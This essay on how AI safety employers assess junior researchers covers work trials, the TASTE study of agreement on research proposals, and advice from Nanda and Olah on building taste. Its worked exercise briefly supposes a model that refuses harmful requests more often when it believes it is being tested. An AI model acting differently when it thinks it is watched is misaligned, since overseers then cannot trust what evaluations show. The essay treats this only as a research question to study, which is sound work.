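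Another suggestion was that mentors rate each departing fellow on research taste, execution speed, communication and independence. Employers already know many of the mentors, so these ratings could carry more weight than ordinary references. Mentors could still inflate the ratings, though, and a factual answer to "who proposed the main experiment?" might be more useful than a score out of five.

Many employers use short tests. METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, pays candidates for work tests and may add an in-person trial of about two days. *Tips for cracking the AI safety technical interview* describes open-ended questions that test how a candidate breaks down and scopes a problem. Strong candidates identify what they need to know first, propose a concrete first step and acknowledge what they are unsure of. Questions about taste are more direct. For example, an interviewer may ask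 which alignment problems are most neglected.

After conducting 70 to 100 interviews for Apollo Research in 2023, Hobbhahn thought that expertise was hard to fake and that the best candidates mostly got the jobs (*Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, 2023). The most persuasive evidence was a finished project similar to the work of the job. If one of two candidates with equally interesting ideas has also spent three months on a project and published the code and a report, the employer can judge that candidate's skill, productivity and endurance.

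Hobbhahn's evidence is one-sided because employers see how their hires turn out but seldom learn how the people they rejected would have done. Nanda disagreed about the earliest stage, CV screening, which he called very noisy. He said that he learns far more from his own ten-hour application task, and that he accepts many people who look mediocre on paper.

### The cost to outsiders

Hiring through trusted referees disadvantages people who don't know any. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a recruitment specialist described being asked to screen for "taste" and judgement without a shared definition of either. Five interviewees on the hiring side described questions about values, such as which events a candidate had attended, that mostly measured familiarity with the community. One candidate was advised to show agency by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would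 count.

Work trials are fairer in one respect, since they let strangers show what they can do. One organisation found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in its trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled by prioritising well, being thorough and thinking independently. But trials take up candidates' time, and in-person ones can require travel, visas and leave from a current job. One experienced professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for one job, 1,996 of those 2,000 hours go to applications that fail. Most of these accounts come from people outside technical research, but a four-week trial would be at least as hard for a junior researcher with a job or a family.

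### The TASTE study

Mentor ratings and interview questions about research ideas are useful only if experienced researchers broadly agree on which ideas are good. Baig and colleagues collected unusually direct evidence on whether they do while building their test for AI models. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 research proposals, three for each of 45 prompts, and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience.

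Four researchers had about six minutes to score each proposal from 1 to 5 and report whether their confidence was weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who hadn't heard the discussion. Random choices would agree half the time.

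| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which fell from 53% to 49%. The headline rise from 53% to 68% comes from discussing the proposals and then keeping only the strongly confident judgements. Among those judgements, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but it isn't certain that discussion helped. The increase is based on 76 comparisons before and 65 after, and is only slightly larger than its standard error. Baig and colleagues think discussion added something, because averaging the partners' original scores gave 57% agreement. But one researcher supplied 30 of the 58 strongly confident preferences in their breakdown by person, and that researcher's agreement rose only from 59% to 62%.

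The recorded discussions help to explain the disagreements. An AI model sorted 129 of them by main cause:

- In 23%, the researchers expected different results, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new settings.
- In 21%, they gave different weights to importance, novelty and how feasible the work was.
- In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal.
- In 9%, one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work.

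Confusing text, unclear prompts and other reasons made up the rest. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a proposal as a simple first step that others could build on, while their partner found it unoriginal. By the end, each understood the other's reasons, but they still ranked the proposals differently.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers gave the same proposal the higher score in an estimated 77% of cases, based on the 85 pairs without a tie. Baig and colleagues also give a stricter figure of 83%, based only on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

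The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and most others were close to chance. Fable 5 reached 69% when the two proposals answered different prompts, partly because it tended to overweight how well a proposal answered its prompt. The comparison somewhat favours people, since they had discussed the proposals and the models hadn't. These scores are from August 2026, so newer models may do better.

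### What TASTE means for hiring

The 77% figure covers pairs where somebody saw a large difference. An employer choosing between two good candidates is more likely to face a close call, and the researchers agreed on those about half the time. One interviewer's quick opinion of a candidate's research idea is therefore weak evidence of taste. A mentor who has watched someone make decisions for months has much more evidence, but TASTE didn't test that kind of judgement. Nor did it test whether people notice an odd result, design a fair comparison or stop at the right time.

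Another weakness of written proposals in hiring is that an AI may have written them. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues secretly entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round for Anthropic's fellowship. One came last, but the other ranked 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that an AI had written either. People supplied some of the taste, because the team had picked the two from 40, but an applicant could also choose from many AI-written proposals.

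Researchers can also agree and be wrong. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked 25 researchers to predict which of two published methods had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority vote was right on 22, no better than chance.

Individual specialists matched their group's majority 75.1% of the time. That is a little more than chance, since each person's own vote counts towards the majority and five people tossing coins would match it about 69% of the time. The extra agreement didn't help the specialists pick winners. The set of pairs was small and deliberately difficult, and people spent only nine minutes on each pair. Still, if employers select for agreement with established researchers, they may partly select for shared mistakes.

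### Learning taste from few examples

Nanda thinks research taste depends partly on talent but is mostly learned. He compares a researcher's intuition to a neural network that starts out poor and improves with examples. A researcher can find out within hours whether a piece of code works, but may need months to find out whether a project was worth doing, so examples of good and bad projects accumulate slowly. On this account, researchers would learn to design experiments before they learn to choose projects, and learn to choose projects before they learn to choose research agendas.

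AI models can learn from past research outcomes, which gives some support to the idea that more examples help. Wen and colleagues raised GPT-4.1's score on their full prediction task from about 51% to 77% by training it on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas with known results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports 77.1% on a similar task for a much smaller model. However, no researcher will experience 6,000 projects, and people may learn from examples quite differently.

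Nanda recommends getting more examples and learning more from each one. Beginners can start with throwaway projects lasting one to five days, then work in sprints of one or two weeks and drop most projects at the end of a sprint. They can also predict a paper's methods and results after reading only its introduction. Before asking a mentor a question, they can write down the answer they expect. If the mentor's answer surprises them, they can ask why and repeat the reasoning back in their own words.

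Nanda also suggests keeping a research log and reviewing each failure to work out whether bad luck, poor execution or a bad decision caused it, because only bad decisions are strong evidence about taste. He finds that people usually become confident in their intuitions well before those intuitions are any good, so it is important to write predictions down.

Olah starts from the same shortage of feedback and proposes five exercises:

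1. List research ideas, ask a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the disagreements.
2. When someone else tries an idea you had, compare the result with what you expected.
3. Interview other researchers about how they choose problems.
4. Read the history of science, and ask why some people saw important directions that others ignored.
5. Look for ways in which your own taste, and your community's, has been wrong.

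Most of these methods give weaker evidence than a completed project, but more of it. A mentor, for example, can rate ten ideas in an hour. Olah also warns against waiting for a brilliant idea before doing any practical work, and suggests helping with someone else's project first.

### One exercise worked through

Suppose the fellow in the invented project has just found that a model refuses harmful requests more often when it believes it is in a test. To try the first exercise, the fellow lists four possible next projects and rates them privately before seeing the mentor's ratings. The private rating is Nanda's addition.

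| Idea | Fellow | Mentor | Mentor's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the experiment on ten more models | 8 | 4 | Shows how common the gap is, but not what causes it |
| Tell the model that the test is only about spelling | 4 | 8 | Takes two days, and either result is informative |
| Train a model to stop noticing tests | 9 | 5 | Nobody could tell whether it had stopped noticing or only stopped mentioning them |
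| Read the refusals for mentions of testing | 6 | 6 | Cheap, and worth doing first |

The fellow's average score is only one point higher than the mentor's, so the gaps on individual ideas are more informative. They show that the fellow overrates large projects and underrates small ones that separate two explanations. For example, if the model refuses just as often in a spelling test, any mention of a test may be enough to make it cautious. If refusals fall back to normal, the model is probably reacting to safety tests in particular. The fellow could make a habit of writing down what each possible result would mean before rating any idea.

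A month later the fellow repeats the exercise with new ideas. Smaller gaps would show that the fellow has become better at predicting this mentor, but the mentor may be wrong. So the fellow should also record what they both expect from the spelling experiment before running it.

### Habits that build ownership

There is much less advice on learning ownership, but the mentors interviewed for MATS in 2023 described some useful habits. When their best fellows got stuck, they read related work, emailed researchers, looked for relevant online groups or asked other fellows. Some mentors also thought fellows could make better use of limited meeting time by getting better at steering meetings and putting the most important points first.

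Employers want people who need little supervision, and people who seek help can still meet that standard. The mentors noted that asking peers saved the mentors time. In the invented project, the fellow who waited for news of the computing cluster only needed to send one message to whoever ran it. A useful rule would be for the fellow to bring the mentor a proposed solution along with the problem, so that the meeting is about a decision and the fellow remains responsible for it.

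Persistence, which the same mentors put first, also needs limits. Nanda advises trying another approach after five hours without learning anything new, and seriously considering another project after two days. The mentors praised staying curious while still looking for a good direction, which is compatible with this advice.

Some parts of ownership probably have to be learned in a real setting. Employers suggested to MATS that fellows contribute to large shared codebases, where they must coordinate with other engineers, and that people pursuing policy careers work in congressional offices or think tanks instead of on standalone projects.

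### Talent, practice and borrowed problems

No published trial seems to have tested whether any of this advice works. Olah cautions that the exercises come from personal experience and helped only the occasional person Olah mentored or managed. A researcher who keeps a careful log and later shows excellent taste might have developed it without the log. Fellowships also select talented people before training them, so their alumni's success doesn't show how much is due to talent and how much to practice. A reasonable test would be to randomly assign some fellows to write down predictions for six months, then compare how well they and the other fellows predict the results of new experiments.

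The specialists' poor predictions don't settle the question either. Wen and colleagues found that even the best-scoring specialist on each topic, chosen after the fact, was right only 60% of the time, and luck alone could produce that. This result gives no evidence that a few specialists are unusually good at predicting, but it also shows that experience didn't guarantee accurate predictions.

Researchers also disagree about whether juniors should choose their own problems early. Nanda advises beginners to take a well-defined problem from a mentor or extend an existing paper, because learning to produce good ideas takes a long time. In the discussion Olah collected, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy said that most of his research errors came from listening to respected mentors' criticisms. Sergey Gorbunov told graduate students not to listen to established researchers at all, since graduate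 school is the place to risk failing. Olah saw a lot of truth in Szegedy's point but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to give advice about it. Olah also thought some students would thrive on setting their own direction, while many would find it very difficult.

A three-month fellowship makes this choice harder. A borrowed problem improves the chance of a good paper, but the paper is little evidence of whether the fellow can choose problems. As a compromise, the fellow could borrow the main project and independently choose several two-day experiments, writing down predictions for each. The fellow would get quick feedback, and the mentor would have something specific to tell an employer.

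The TASTE results suggest that juniors should be careful about imitating a mentor. If two researchers often disagree about which proposal is better, a junior who copies one mentor's ratings will learn some of that mentor's quirks. Asking several mentors would reduce this problem, but wouldn't correct mistakes they all share. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) treats taste as a property of institutions that AI models can learn from publication records. A junior could similarly absorb a community's preferences, which is a good reason to do Olah's fifth exercise.

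A mentor's reasons for rating an idea are probably more useful to a junior researcher than the rating itself, because the reasons show why the two disagree. If the mentor expects a different experimental result, the junior can sometimes run the experiment. If they weigh novelty against importance differently, no experiment will settle the disagreement, and the junior has to decide whether the mentor's priorities make sense. If one of them has misread the idea, the disagreement teaches the junior nothing about taste.

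### Practising when AI does the work

AI could remove some of the tasks that help juniors develop judgement. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) warns that someone who delegates experiment planning may never learn what makes evidence decisive. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) recommends that early-career researchers do the skill-building parts of research without AI until they can perform and assess them independently. *Learning by Collaborating in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that AI now supports many tasks that once needed close supervision, and argues that mentors should concentrate on judgement. All three papers base their advice on reasoning, not on a measured loss of skill.

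Nanda, by contrast, encourages beginners to use AI heavily for coding, reading and criticism. If an AI agent can run an experiment in two days that used to take a month, each year a junior could see many more of the outcomes he says juniors lack. The benefit would depend on the junior predicting each result and then examining it.

Which tasks the junior hands to an agent probably matters most. In the invented project, the fellow could have an agent write the code in weeks 3 and 4 and lose little practice in taste. If the agent also chose the comparison in week 2 and checked the hundred answers in week 5, the fellow might finish sooner but would miss the two best chances to learn why an experiment can mislead.
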